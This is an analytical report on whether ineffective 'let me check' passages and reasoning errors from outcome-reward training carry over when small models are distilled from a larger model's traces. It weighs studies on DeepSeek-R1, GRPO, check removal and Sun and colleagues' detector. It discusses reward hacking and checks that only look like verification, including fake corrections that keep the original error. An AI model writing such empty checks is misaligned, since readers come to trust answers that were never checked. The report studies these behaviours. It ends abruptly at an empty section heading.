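# Whether reasoning errors and spurious verification survive distillation into smaller models

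## Reasoning traces, outcome rewards and distillation

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, made such models widely known. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The score usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. Developers train many smaller reasoning models more cheaply by having them imitate a large model's written reasoning.

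Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* that rewarding only the final answer teaches a model to write useless checks of its own work, and that smaller models trained to imitate it then pick up both this habit and its faulty reasoning. This suggestion combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

### What a trace looks like

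A model's trace is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the trace and the answer as distinct outputs, which is useful because a faulty trace can still end in a right answer.

Take an invented example. Someone buys six boxes of tiles at 14 dollars a box and pays with a 100-dollar note. How much change is due? A model might write:

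> Six boxes at 14 dollars come to 6 × 14 = 74 dollars. The change is then 100 − 74 = 26 dollars. Wait, let me check the multiplication. 6 × 10 = 60 and 6 × 4 = 24, and 60 + 24 = 84, not 74. So the boxes cost 84 dollars, and the change is 100 − 84 = 16 dollars.

It then gives its answer, 16 dollars. The first sentence contains a slip. The passage from "Wait" to "not 74" is a check, meaning a passage presented as verifying, testing or reconsidering earlier steps. This check is useful because it calculates the product a different way and exposes the slip, which the last sentence corrects.

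A small change would make the check worthless. Suppose the trace had continued, "Wait, let me check the multiplication. 6 × 14 = 74, yes, that is right." The opening words are the same, but the error remains and the answer stays at 26. In the rest of this report, an ineffective check is one that does not change the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Sun and colleagues use a wider term, spurious verification, which covers both superficial checks like this one and misguided ones, such as a check that replaces a correct 84 with 74. Their term also implies a cause, since they attribute the behaviour to outcome rewards.

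Real traces are much longer, and their checks are harder to classify. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes one from the data on which DeepSeek trained its small models. The task is to find the one whole number n for which the minimum of a certain sum is an integer. The trace first derives the formula √(n⁴ + 289) for the minimum. After a remark that this seems too simple, a numbered list mostly restates the derivation and ends with a statement that it checks out. Later, the trace substitutes n = 12 and gets 12⁴ + 17² = 21,025, which is 145², a check that could have failed. It then turns to whether 12 is the only solution, and relies on the problem's statement that there is exactly one. The answer is correct, but all three passages have the same conscientious tone, so the tone doesn't show which of them, if any, made a correct answer more likely.

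### Rewarding the final answer

An outcome reward is a training reward that depends on the final answer and not on the steps that led to it. Guo and colleagues used a simple one to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. On mathematics problems, a program gave an attempt 1 if its final answer matched a stored reference answer and 0 otherwise. On programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. The training algorithm then made attempts that scored above average for their question more likely and the rest less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each. A second reward, with equal weight, went to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer inside the correct tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The team left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because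 their correctness is hard to determine.

During the training run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "verify", "mistake" and "check" also became five to seven times as frequent in its output.

On the tile question, an attempt that makes an error, checks its work and corrects the error scores 1. An attempt that multiplies correctly the first time and then adds an empty check also scores 1. An attempt that gives 26 as its final answer scores 0, even though its subtraction was correct. Because the score applies to the whole attempt, the empty check in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the multiplication.

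The main alternative is a process reward, which scores each step of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues tried this and list it among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a learned judge also risks reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Training for the final R1 did add rewards for keeping to one language and, on general questions, for being helpful and harmless. The correctness score on mathematics, code and logic still came from the answer alone.

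### Training on another model's traces

Distillation here means training one model, the student, to reproduce the traces of another, the teacher, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Training raises the probability that the student assigns to each of the teacher's tokens, given the question and the teacher's preceding tokens, through the end of the answer.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts and gets one score for each whole attempt. In distillation, the student makes no attempts to be scored and is instead trained to predict every token of text from another source. If the tile trace were in the training data, the student would be trained to write "74" after "6 × 14 =", and also to write the "Wait" and the correction. Plain imitation has no way to mark the "74" as a mistake and the later text as its correction.

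Much of the research on this subject builds on DeepSeek's recipe for its small models. Guo and colleagues began with several thousand traces from R1-Zero that had correct final answers. Human annotators and a language model rewrote these in a conversational first-person style. The team says it preferred reasoning that included reflection and verification, and concedes that such a style may win unwarranted trust from users. The team trained a fresh model on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning to it. From the resulting checkpoint, they sampled several traces for each of a large set of questions and kept only those that ended in the correct answer, a rule this report calls the answer filter. Further filters removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

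That left about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. The full set has 804,745 samples, including 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in code. The mathematics samples average about 6,000 tokens.

The company then trained six existing open models on this set for two to three passes, using only supervised learning and no reinforcement learning. Four were Qwen models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and two were Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion.

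Two details bear on Sun and colleagues' suggestion. The teacher was an intermediate version of R1, not the released model. The checks in its traces also have at least two possible sources, the outcome reward and the style that DeepSeek's staff chose for the starting examples. R1-Zero had no such examples and still came to use checking words more often, so the reward very likely has some effect, but a given check in a distilled Qwen model may not come from it.

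Distillation became popular because it takes little compute and gives good results. Guo and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, and the distilled model of the same size beat it on every benchmark in the comparison. Distillation is still in use. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (September 2026) describes supervised training on a large teacher's traces as a practical way to give smaller models strong reasoning ability. It names four projects that rely on such traces, including OpenThoughts and s1K.

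Commercial models of 2026 tend to combine these methods. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes Mistral AI's small reasoning models, which have 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters. Each starts with supervised training on reasoning traces, as DeepSeek's students did, and then goes through reinforcement learning and preference training. Ordinary supervised training on traces made the smallest model brittle and wordy, and its output sometimes never ended, so the developers used logit distillation from a larger Mistral model, Magistral Small 1.2. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not only the token that appears in the text. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, call supervised training followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe for reasoning models. Findings about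 DeepSeek's students, which had only the supervised training, may therefore not apply to models like Mistral's.

### The hypothesis and its parts

Sun and colleagues approached the question by studying what they call reasoning hallucinations, which are coherent and persuasive traces that contain a factual or logical error and lead to a wrong conclusion. To keep only persuasive traces in their dataset, they discarded those whose reasoning was plainly illogical. For borderline cases, they gave two annotators between three and eight minutes, depending on the subject, to find the error. If the annotators passed a trace that was wrong, it counted as a hallucination. The tile trace that "confirms" 74 and answers 26 has the structure of a reasoning hallucination, but few readers would find it persuasive.

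Within such traces they found what looked like faulty checking, where the model revised correct steps into incorrect ones. In a May 2025 appendix, they hypothesize that this may reflect superficial or misguided validation in pursuit of higher reward, and add: "This behavior can persist through distillation into smaller models, propagating reasoning hallucinations." In the main text they are firmer about the cause, describing the misguided validation as driven by the reward, but they write only that such habits "may propagate", citing a paper on scaling laws in pretraining.

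This is a hypothesis because the traces they analysed came from two of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek had trained these models by imitation, the last step in the supposed chain, and they inferred from the traces what had happened at the first step.

People who read a trace to decide whether to trust an answer will tend to count a visible check in its favour. Wang and colleagues warn that the structured, persuasive output of reasoning models already makes errors harder for users to detect. If small models inherit the wording of checks without the ability to catch errors, a line such as "let me verify" gives these readers almost no reason to trust the answer.

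For the hypothesis to be true as a whole, four things have to hold:

- Rewarding only the final answer leads a model to write ineffective checks.
- Those checks appear in the traces that developers collect, after whatever filtering they apply.
- The student copies them.
- Because of this, the student makes more errors, or misses more of the errors it makes, than it otherwise would.

Any of these claims could be false. Ineffective checks might come from human-chosen examples or from text that the model saw before any reinforcement learning. A filter might remove them, although the answer filter is unlikely to, since an ineffective check doesn't make a correct answer wrong. The last claim is the hardest to establish because small models make more mistakes than large ones anyway. A student's errors are evidence only when compared with a baseline, ideally the same student after different training.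 Copied checks also aren't necessarily harmful. Hu and colleagues describe research in which reflection seldom changed a model's final answer, yet training on traces that contained reflection made the model's first answer more accurate. This suggests that a check that does nothing in the teacher's trace could still be useful for training.

"Survive distillation" is also ambiguous, because three different things could survive.

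A student model trained on hundreds of thousands of traces containing "Wait, let me check" may copy the wording of its teacher's checks, writing the phrase in the same places and about as often. Counting phrases is enough to test this.

The ability to catch errors is separate from the habit of using the phrase. In the tile example, it means recalculating the product and acting on the result when it is 84 instead of 74. A student model could use the phrase without having the ability, or recalculate without using the phrase. To test for the ability, a researcher has to show the model an error and see whether it recovers.

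Filtering traces by their final answers only partly protects against specific errors, such as computing 6 × 14 as 74. The filter removes a trace if the error leads to a wrong final answer, but keeps it if the teacher later corrects the error or a second mistake cancels it out. To show that such an error passed from teacher to student, a study would have to find the same wrong step in both and show that the student would not have made it without the teacher's traces.

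## How to tell whether a written check does any work

An ineffective check doesn't change the model's chance of reaching the right answer, but that chance can't be measured from a single trace. Suppose the model in the tile example gets 84 at first, recalculates 6 × 14 and gets 84 again. The recalculation doesn't change this answer, but the same habit would have corrected a trace that began with 74. To find out whether checks have any effect, researchers have to compare the answers before and after a check, or the results with and without it, across many traces.

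### Comparing answers before and after

The simplest method is to count how often the answer changes after a model first proposes one. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that proposed a possible final answer (a candidate), and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marks. The team treated everything after the first candidate as reflection and compared each candidate with the one before it to see whether the answer had changed.

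More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

This count leaves out any check that comes before the first candidate answer. In the tile trace, the model states 26 dollars before it writes "Wait", so the correction would count. If it had written "Wait" right after "74 dollars", Kang and colleagues' method would have treated the correction as ordinary reasoning.

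Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included these earlier checks in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They split the traces of four models into steps and had GPT-5 label the reflective steps, in which a model comments on its own reasoning. These steps often made up about a third of a trace or more. GPT-5 then separated attempts at a new approach from rechecks of something the model had already derived. In Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, rechecks accounted for 40–58% of the reflective steps, and about 85–95% of them confirmed the earlier result.

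These percentages make checks look worse than they are, because a check has nothing to correct when the earlier result is right. A more informative measure is how often a model recovers from a wrong answer. *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the first solution in a trace with later ones, using five models on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For Qwen3-32B on the mathematics examination, leaving out cases where both solutions were right, 79.9% stayed wrong, 7.1% went from wrong to right and 13.0% went from right to wrong. So about 8% of the wrong first solutions led to a right one (7.1 out of 87.0). This was the highest rate in the comparison, and the lowest was about 1%, for a distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the science questions. Kang and colleagues found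 similar rates in small models they had trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, where the candidate after a wrong one was right between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also claim that when the model's first solution is correct, later solutions have up to a 21.2% chance of misleading it. Their figures don't support this, because their total leaves out the cases where both solutions were right.

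In their results, more cases went from right to wrong than from wrong to right for every model and both sets of questions, whereas Kang and colleagues found that reflection helps slightly. Both teams tested Qwen3-8B on the same 2025 examination and reached opposite conclusions, possibly because they compared different things. If a model writes out a faulty alternative solution but still gives its first answer at the end, the fault would count against it only in a comparison of solutions.

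### Removing the checks

Counting how often an answer changes after a check doesn't show that the check caused the change. Removing the checks is a more direct test. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as a candidate answer appeared. Traces became 29.9% shorter, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points on the 2025 examination and by 3.0 on MATH500, an easier set. Part of the loss may come from the detector's false alarms, which cut the model off before it has an answer.

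Stopping at the first answer also removes any new approach the model would have tried afterwards. Long and colleagues removed only the rechecks. They trained a classifier to recognise the sentence that begins a recheck, then inserted a statement that the result needed no further checking and that the model should move on. Across five sets of mathematics problems, this shortened traces by 11–13% on average. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B and 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the students described in the previous section.

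The inserted statement makes the test slightly unfair, because it describes the result as correct even when the result is wrong. A plain "No need to check" was less forceful, but it often failed because the model started the recheck again.

Long and colleagues then tried to remove only the unnecessary rechecks. They collected 10,000 past rechecks, which GPT-5 labelled as necessary or unnecessary. Whenever the model began a new recheck, their system looked up the 30 most similar ones and intervened only if more than 80% of them were unnecessary. This still shortened traces by 8–9%. Accuracy rose by about half a point for Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, and fell by 0.9 points for the DeepSeek student. Many rechecks are therefore unnecessary, and it is partly predictable which ones.

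About 30% of the rechecks in that collection counted as necessary, compared with 5–15% in the team's earlier count. The collection used different problems, and the team had dropped cases that GPT-5 labelled unclear, so either difference could explain the gap. The share of necessary rechecks seems to depend a good deal on the problems and the labelling.

### Resampling from the start of a check

Another test is to have the model continue several times from the point where a check begins. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek's smallest student model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to study reflections that merely affirm what the model has already written. A larger language model identified these reflections in traces for 500 mathematics problems, with 80.6% accuracy against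 human labels.

For a small sample of reflections, Liu and colleagues took the eight most probable first words and continued the trace from each. For self-affirming reflections, the continuations differed widely, and some went on solving the problem instead of reflecting. The continuations were much more alike for other reflections. The model also gave lower probabilities to the first words of self-affirming reflections. Whether the model writes one seems to depend partly on chance in sampling.

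To remove these checks, the team set the probability of "Wait" to zero whenever the model gave it a low probability. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% and left accuracy nearly unchanged. Three of the five were DeepSeek students, and the effect was largest in the smallest of the three.

An example in their paper shows that a written check can confirm the arithmetic in a step but miss a wrong factor. The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf if each subject must stay together. The trace calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds that this is correct. The multiplication is right, but the 6 should be a 2 because there are only two ways to order the two blocks of books, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. The printed trace has gaps, so the model may have dealt with this error in a part that isn't shown.

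Resampling could in principle test whether a check meets the definition of ineffective. One would continue the trace many times from just before the check and many times from just after it, then compare how often the answer is right. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They took traces in which both the first and later solutions were right, went back by varying distances, and generated new endings. Errors were only 3.7% as frequent when the new ending started in the first solution as when it started in a later one. This suggests that later solutions are fragile even when they reach the right answer, but it compares different parts of a trace, not the same part with and without a check.

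### Altering a check

Removing a passage also shortens the trace, which could itself affect the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore kept each sentence but changed its numbers by one to three. They then ended the reasoning with the words "The final result is" and measured the probability the model assigned to its original answer. If the probability hardly changed, the sentence had little influence.

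They did this with the preceding text intact and again after altering the numbers in all of it. Their score is the average size of the two effects:

> score = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

Here y is the model's answer after its full trace, s is the sentence, C is the preceding text, and s′ and C′ are the same sentence and text with altered numbers. The first difference shows whether the model needs the sentence when the earlier reasoning is sound. The second shows whether the sentence can still lead the model to its answer when the earlier reasoning is damaged. This matters more for a check, since a check is supposed to help when something has gone wrong.

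Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of the steps of Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters. Most of these decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a small Nvidia model checked a trigonometric simplification by working through it again. Altering the numbers in the check changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier text was intact.

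They also found cases in which the model did not use a correct check. They altered the numbers earlier in a trace but kept the original check, which contained the correct calculation, and the model still gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers. When they adjusted the model's internal activity while it processed the check, it recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. A model can therefore fail to use a correct check even when it is capable of using it.

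The score does not distinguish harmful influence from helpful influence, and it tracks the model's own answer, which may be wrong. A sentence can also get a low score because another sentence contains the same information.

In a related failure, a model rewords an error but keeps relying on it. Jiang and colleagues took errors from the first fifth of Qwen3-8B's traces and inserted a prompt telling the model there was a mistake. While the model was still on its first solution, it made a real correction 67.1% of the time. In 32.4% of cases, it changed some of the text but carried on from the original error. During later solutions, these fake corrections rose to 64.2%, and the model refused to correct anything in another 31.1% of cases, which leaves less than 5% for real corrections.

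It also matters which error the model corrects. Jiang and colleagues arranged the errors in a trace as trees, linking each error to the one that led to it. When they corrected a later error by hand, the original error kept producing new ones. Correcting the original slowed the spread considerably. In the tile trace, a check that recalculates 100 − 74 will confirm 26 every time, because the error isn't in the subtraction.

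### Checks as insurance

A check that changes nothing may still be sensible. Suppose a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, and its checks correct a third of the errors without introducing any. About 97% of the checks will change nothing, but checking every answer will still reduce the share of wrong answers from 10% to 6.7%. If the model can't predict which answers are wrong, there is reason to check them all.

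The removal tests partly support this. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, the share of wrong answers rose by a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%. When Long and colleagues suppressed every recheck they detected, wrong answers became 7–10% more frequent, depending on the model. These effects are small in percentage points, but they would matter to someone who relies on the answers.

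On the other hand, both teams found that the models reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones, where mistakes are more likely. The rechecks also offer little protection, since the models recovered from so few of their wrong answers. And if a simple lookup of similar cases can remove many rechecks without loss, the models are writing more of them than their error rates justify.

The insurance argument does show that a low rate of changed answers can't prove that checks are useless unless we also know how often there was an error to catch. So the behavioural evidence supports only the modest conclusion that many individual checks do nothing, while checking as a whole prevents some errors but uses many tokens.

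### Sun and colleagues' reasoning score

Sun and colleagues developed a measure called the reasoning score to study what happens inside a model while it writes a faulty trace.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which revises an internal representation. The model then converts the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. In a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply the same conversion to an earlier layer's output to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there.

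The reasoning score measures how far these early predictions are from the final one. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

> JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½ (p + q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another. For each token in a reasoning step, Sun and colleagues calculated this divergence between the final layer and each of several late layers. They then averaged over the layers and over the tokens in the step:

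> R(step) = mean over tokens t and late layers j of JSD(q_final(t), q_j(t))

They interpret a high score as a sign of deep reasoning, because the late layers are still changing the prediction, and a low score as a sign of shallow pattern matching, because the prediction settled before those layers.

To test this, they took 300 school-level word problems and had GPT-4o add an irrelevant remark to each. Such remarks are known to mislead reasoning models. In correct responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, steps that GPT-4o judged to have been misled by the remark scored significantly lower than the others. This is reasonable evidence that low scores are associated with one kind of shallow processing. We can infer little from it about what a very high score means, and the argument about checks depends on very high scores.

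### Score spikes and spurious verification

Sun and colleagues first compared a faulty and a sound response that the 7-billion-parameter student gave to the same problem. In the faulty one, they noticed that some steps with unusually high scores changed correct reasoning into incorrect reasoning. They call this overthinking.

They then looked for it more widely by collecting triples of consecutive steps. Stable triples came from sound traces and had nearly constant scores. Rising triples came from faulty traces, and their scores jumped by more than 1 between the second and third steps. A triple counted as an extreme spike if its third step scored above 4. In these triples, the second step was often right and the third wrong.

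Sun and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words it is writing. Steps with higher reasoning scores generally had lower perplexity. The third steps of the extreme triples were an exception, with high scores but also higher perplexity than the matching steps in stable triples. They took this as a sign of spurious verification.

The first of several problems with this conclusion is the choice of triples. All the extreme spikes came from traces that ended in a wrong answer, and all the stable triples came from sound traces. A trace that starts correctly and ends in a wrong answer must go wrong somewhere. To show that spikes mark harmful steps, one would also have to check whether the third step was usually right in spikes from sound traces.

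The threshold also has a weak basis. Sun and colleagues say they derived the value of 4 from case analysis. That value must refer to rescaled scores, because the divergence can't exceed 1. In their worked example, they multiply the scores by 100,000, which would put the threshold at 0.00004 on the original scale.

GPT-4o judged whether steps were right or wrong. It was told to decide whether a step was consistent with the final answer, but its prompt contained only the step and the answer, without the question. This makes intermediate steps hard to judge. For example, a judge shown "6 × 14 = 84" and the answer 16 has little basis for a decision without knowing about the 100-dollar note in the question.

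Finally, the definition of a triple does not require the third step to be a check. The team split traces at paragraph breaks and at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", so a spike could fall on a recheck, a new approach or an ordinary calculation. They inferred from the scores and individual examples that the model was verifying something.

A resampling test would have avoided most of these difficulties. Sun and colleagues had already used one to build their dataset. They marked a trace as faulty only if, from some step onward, more than 90% of 16 fresh continuations failed. Resampling just before and just after each spike would have shown whether the spike lowered the chance of a right answer.

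Judging by the behavioural counts, harmful checks seem to exist but to be uncommon. In Kang and colleagues' data, fewer than 10% of reflections changed the answer, even counting changes from one wrong answer to another. Sun and colleagues studied persuasive traces that had gone wrong, where such harm would be concentrated.

### Three patterns and a detector

From this work, Sun and colleagues describe three patterns in faulty traces:

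- The reasoning score fluctuates strongly in the first half of the trace. They measure this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.
- In the last quarter of the trace, the model pays attention to earlier steps with abnormal scores. For each late step, they find the five earlier steps with the highest attention weights (which show how much the model draws on each part of the text). They then count how many of the five have a score above 4 or in the lowest quarter for that trace.
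- The reasoning score rises together with perplexity, when normally one falls as the other rises. This is the pattern that they link to spurious verification.

They tested the patterns on ReTruthQA, a dataset they built for the purpose. It has 57 questions in mathematics, 88 in science and 184 that require combining several facts, and it contains 2,144 traces from DeepSeek's 7- and 14-billion-parameter students. In the 7-billion model, faulty traces had significantly stronger fluctuations and more attention to abnormal steps in all three subjects.

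Their detector, called RHD for Reasoning Hallucination Detection, adds up four quantities with adjustable weights: the average reasoning score and one measure for each pattern. They report its performance as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 0.5. For traces from the 7-billion-parameter student, the results were as follows, next to those of EigenScore, another method that uses a model's internal activity, and GPT-4o acting as a judge:

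| Questions | RHD | EigenScore | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.798 | 0.754 | 0.751 |
| Science | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Several facts | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.712 |

On the 14-billion-parameter student, RHD scored 0.729, 0.765 and 0.726, while EigenScore scored 0.671, 0.615 and 0.672. In science, a model trained to grade individual reasoning steps came closer to RHD, at 0.727.

This detector is useful but far from reliable. The team kept one faulty and one sound trace per question for this test, so the mathematics results come from at most 57 pairs, and a lead of 0.04 could be due to chance.

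The detector's success also provides little support for the idea of spurious verification. Sun and colleagues chose the weights separately for each model and subject. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best weight for the third pattern was zero both in science and on questions that combine facts. On the questions that combine facts, the detector used only attention to abnormal steps and still reached 0.736. The third pattern did contribute in mathematics, but a signal that helps to pick out faulty traces need not be the cause of the faults.

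### From the student back to the teacher

The largest gap in the argument is that it doesn't establish where the behaviour came from. Both models were students trained only by imitation, so outcome rewards could have influenced them only through the teacher's traces, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure the teacher.

Sun and colleagues' results would look the same if the underlying Qwen models had these habits before distillation, or if small models spoil correct steps because they are weak. Deciding between these explanations would require applying the score to the teacher, and to the student before and after distillation. The score can be computed only with access to a model's internal activity. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so this is possible for R1, but its size is an obstacle. Sun and colleagues also ran two training experiments, one with a reward based on the reasoning score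 (GRPO-R) and one with distillation data chosen by the detector. In both, they compared the accuracy of the resulting models, which doesn't show whether a student had copied its teacher's checks.

They cite *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?* as evidence that such habits spread through distillation. Judging by its title and subtitle, the paper is about a scaling law for pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a large body of text. A scaling law describes how performance changes with the size of the model or the amount of data. Such a result would at best indirectly support a claim about students and teachers.

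Four of the eight models Kang and colleagues studied had gone through reinforcement learning and four were distilled. They included a later version of R1 and an 8-billion-parameter student of it. In both groups, most reflections confirmed an answer the model had already given. One would expect this if students copy their teachers' habit of confirming answers. But since all eight models had the habit, this rough comparison can't show that any of them got it by copying.

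When Long and colleagues suppressed rechecks in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models that Sun and colleagues studied, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The drop was larger than in either of the other models Long and colleagues tested. Unless the sentence inserted to suppress the rechecks itself lowered accuracy, the rechecks were fixing more answers than they spoiled. Misguided checks may well explain some of the model's persuasive wrong answers, but they are not typical of its checking as a whole.

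## How rewarding only the final answer could produce ineffective checks

The models Sun and colleagues studied were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning, so better evidence about the reward comes from the training algorithm, from models trained with it, and from experiments that changed the reward.

### How GRPO assigns credit

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the dominant algorithm for training on tasks whose answers a program can check. For each question, the model writes a group of attempts, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each one:

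> A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in an attempt if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) points out that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

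Suppose a model writes eight traces for one question, five right and three wrong. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each token in a right trace then has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.775, and each token in a wrong trace has (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.291. (This leaves out an adjustment for length, which comes up below.)

If checks are equally common in right and wrong traces, training on average neither increases nor decreases checking, because the positive advantages of the five right traces (5 × 0.775) cancel the negative advantages of the three wrong ones (3 × 1.291).

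Suppose that four of the right traces and one of the wrong ones contain a check. The net push is 4 × 0.775 − 1.291 = +1.81, so the model becomes more likely to write checks, even if none of the five checks did anything. This split could easily be a coincidence, since it would occur 27% of the time if the five traces with checks were chosen at random from the eight.

Coincidence alone can't explain a steady increase in ineffective checks, though, because chance pairings of checks with right answers and with wrong answers cancel out on average. An outcome reward can make ineffective checks more common over thousands of rounds only if checks correlate with right answers for some lasting reason.

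Attempts that include checks may be rewarded more often because some checks do catch errors. Useful and useless checks often open with the same words, so encouraging useful checks probably encourages useless ones as well. Another possible reason is that a model with a definite answer has something to check, whereas a model that is stuck may reach its length limit first. The tendency of models to reflect more on easy problems doesn't by itself encourage checking, because all the attempts in a group answer the same question.

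The adjustment for length could also matter. The version of GRPO that Li and Ng set out divides each attempt's contribution equally among its tokens. In a wrong trace of 1,000 tokens, each token gets −1.291 / 1,000. If empty checks pad the same trace to 2,000 tokens, each token gets half as much, so training discourages the wording of a long wrong trace less than that of a short one. This would tend to preserve empty checks in wrong traces, where Sun and colleagues looked for them. Padding dilutes the encouragement in right traces in the same way.

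An outcome reward is zero at every token except the last. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of reward design by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), calls this sparsity the root cause of the difficulty in assigning credit to individual steps. The arithmetic above supports this claim, but it shows only that ineffective checks could spread in this way.

### Li and Ng's theory of hallucination

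Li and Ng claim more broadly that outcome rewards make models state more falsehoods. They first compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked this training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 45.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were truthful, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general-purpose model. On HaluEval, where a model picks the factually correct answer from two, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%.

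They then read 200 cases from HaluEval that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from a wrong step in its reasoning. In a smaller group, which they label "overthink", the reasoning could have led to the right answer, but the model continued and ended with a wrong one. These cases are the closest in their data to spurious verification.

To explain why an outcome reward might cause such errors, they offer three theorems. The first concerns noise. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. With a reward of 1 or 0 and the simplest training rule, only right answers change the model, and Li and Ng give the variance of the update as

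> p(1 − p) × ‖∇ log π(y*)‖²

where the second factor is the squared size of the update that a right answer y* produces. They describe this variance as extremely high when p is small. By their own formula it is low. What grows is the spread relative to the average update, √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. So training on hard questions is noisy, as they say. But noise has no preferred direction, and it isn't clear why it should produce more falsehoods and not just slower learning.

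The second theorem concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. Li and Ng argue that a model has to keep trying varied outputs to find rare right answers, which keeps entropy high and makes invented content more likely. Their proof assumes that every unexplored output keeps some minimum probability, but a plain outcome reward doesn't impose this. Hu and colleagues describe research in which entropy collapsed during basic reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the theorem requires.

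The third theorem is more convincing. A model that always gives the same wrong answer always scores 0, so it gets no signal to change. GRPO has the same problem, because if every attempt in a group scores 0, none is above or below the mean. This explains how an error can survive training, but only when the model already gives the wrong answer with high probability.

The theorems also assume a training rule in which wrong attempts have no effect. But GRPO, which Li and Ng use in their experiments, pushes the model away from wrong attempts whenever the group also contains a right one. None of the three theorems is about checks, so even if they all held, they would explain why a model makes errors or keeps them but not why it writes "let me verify" to no purpose.

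The observation behind the theory is disputed. Hu and colleagues contrast it with research in which supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. They also describe findings that reinforcement learning makes models less willing to decline a question. A simple explanation is that, under an outcome reward, "I don't know" scores 0 while a guess sometimes scores 1.

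### Tiny models that check their own steps

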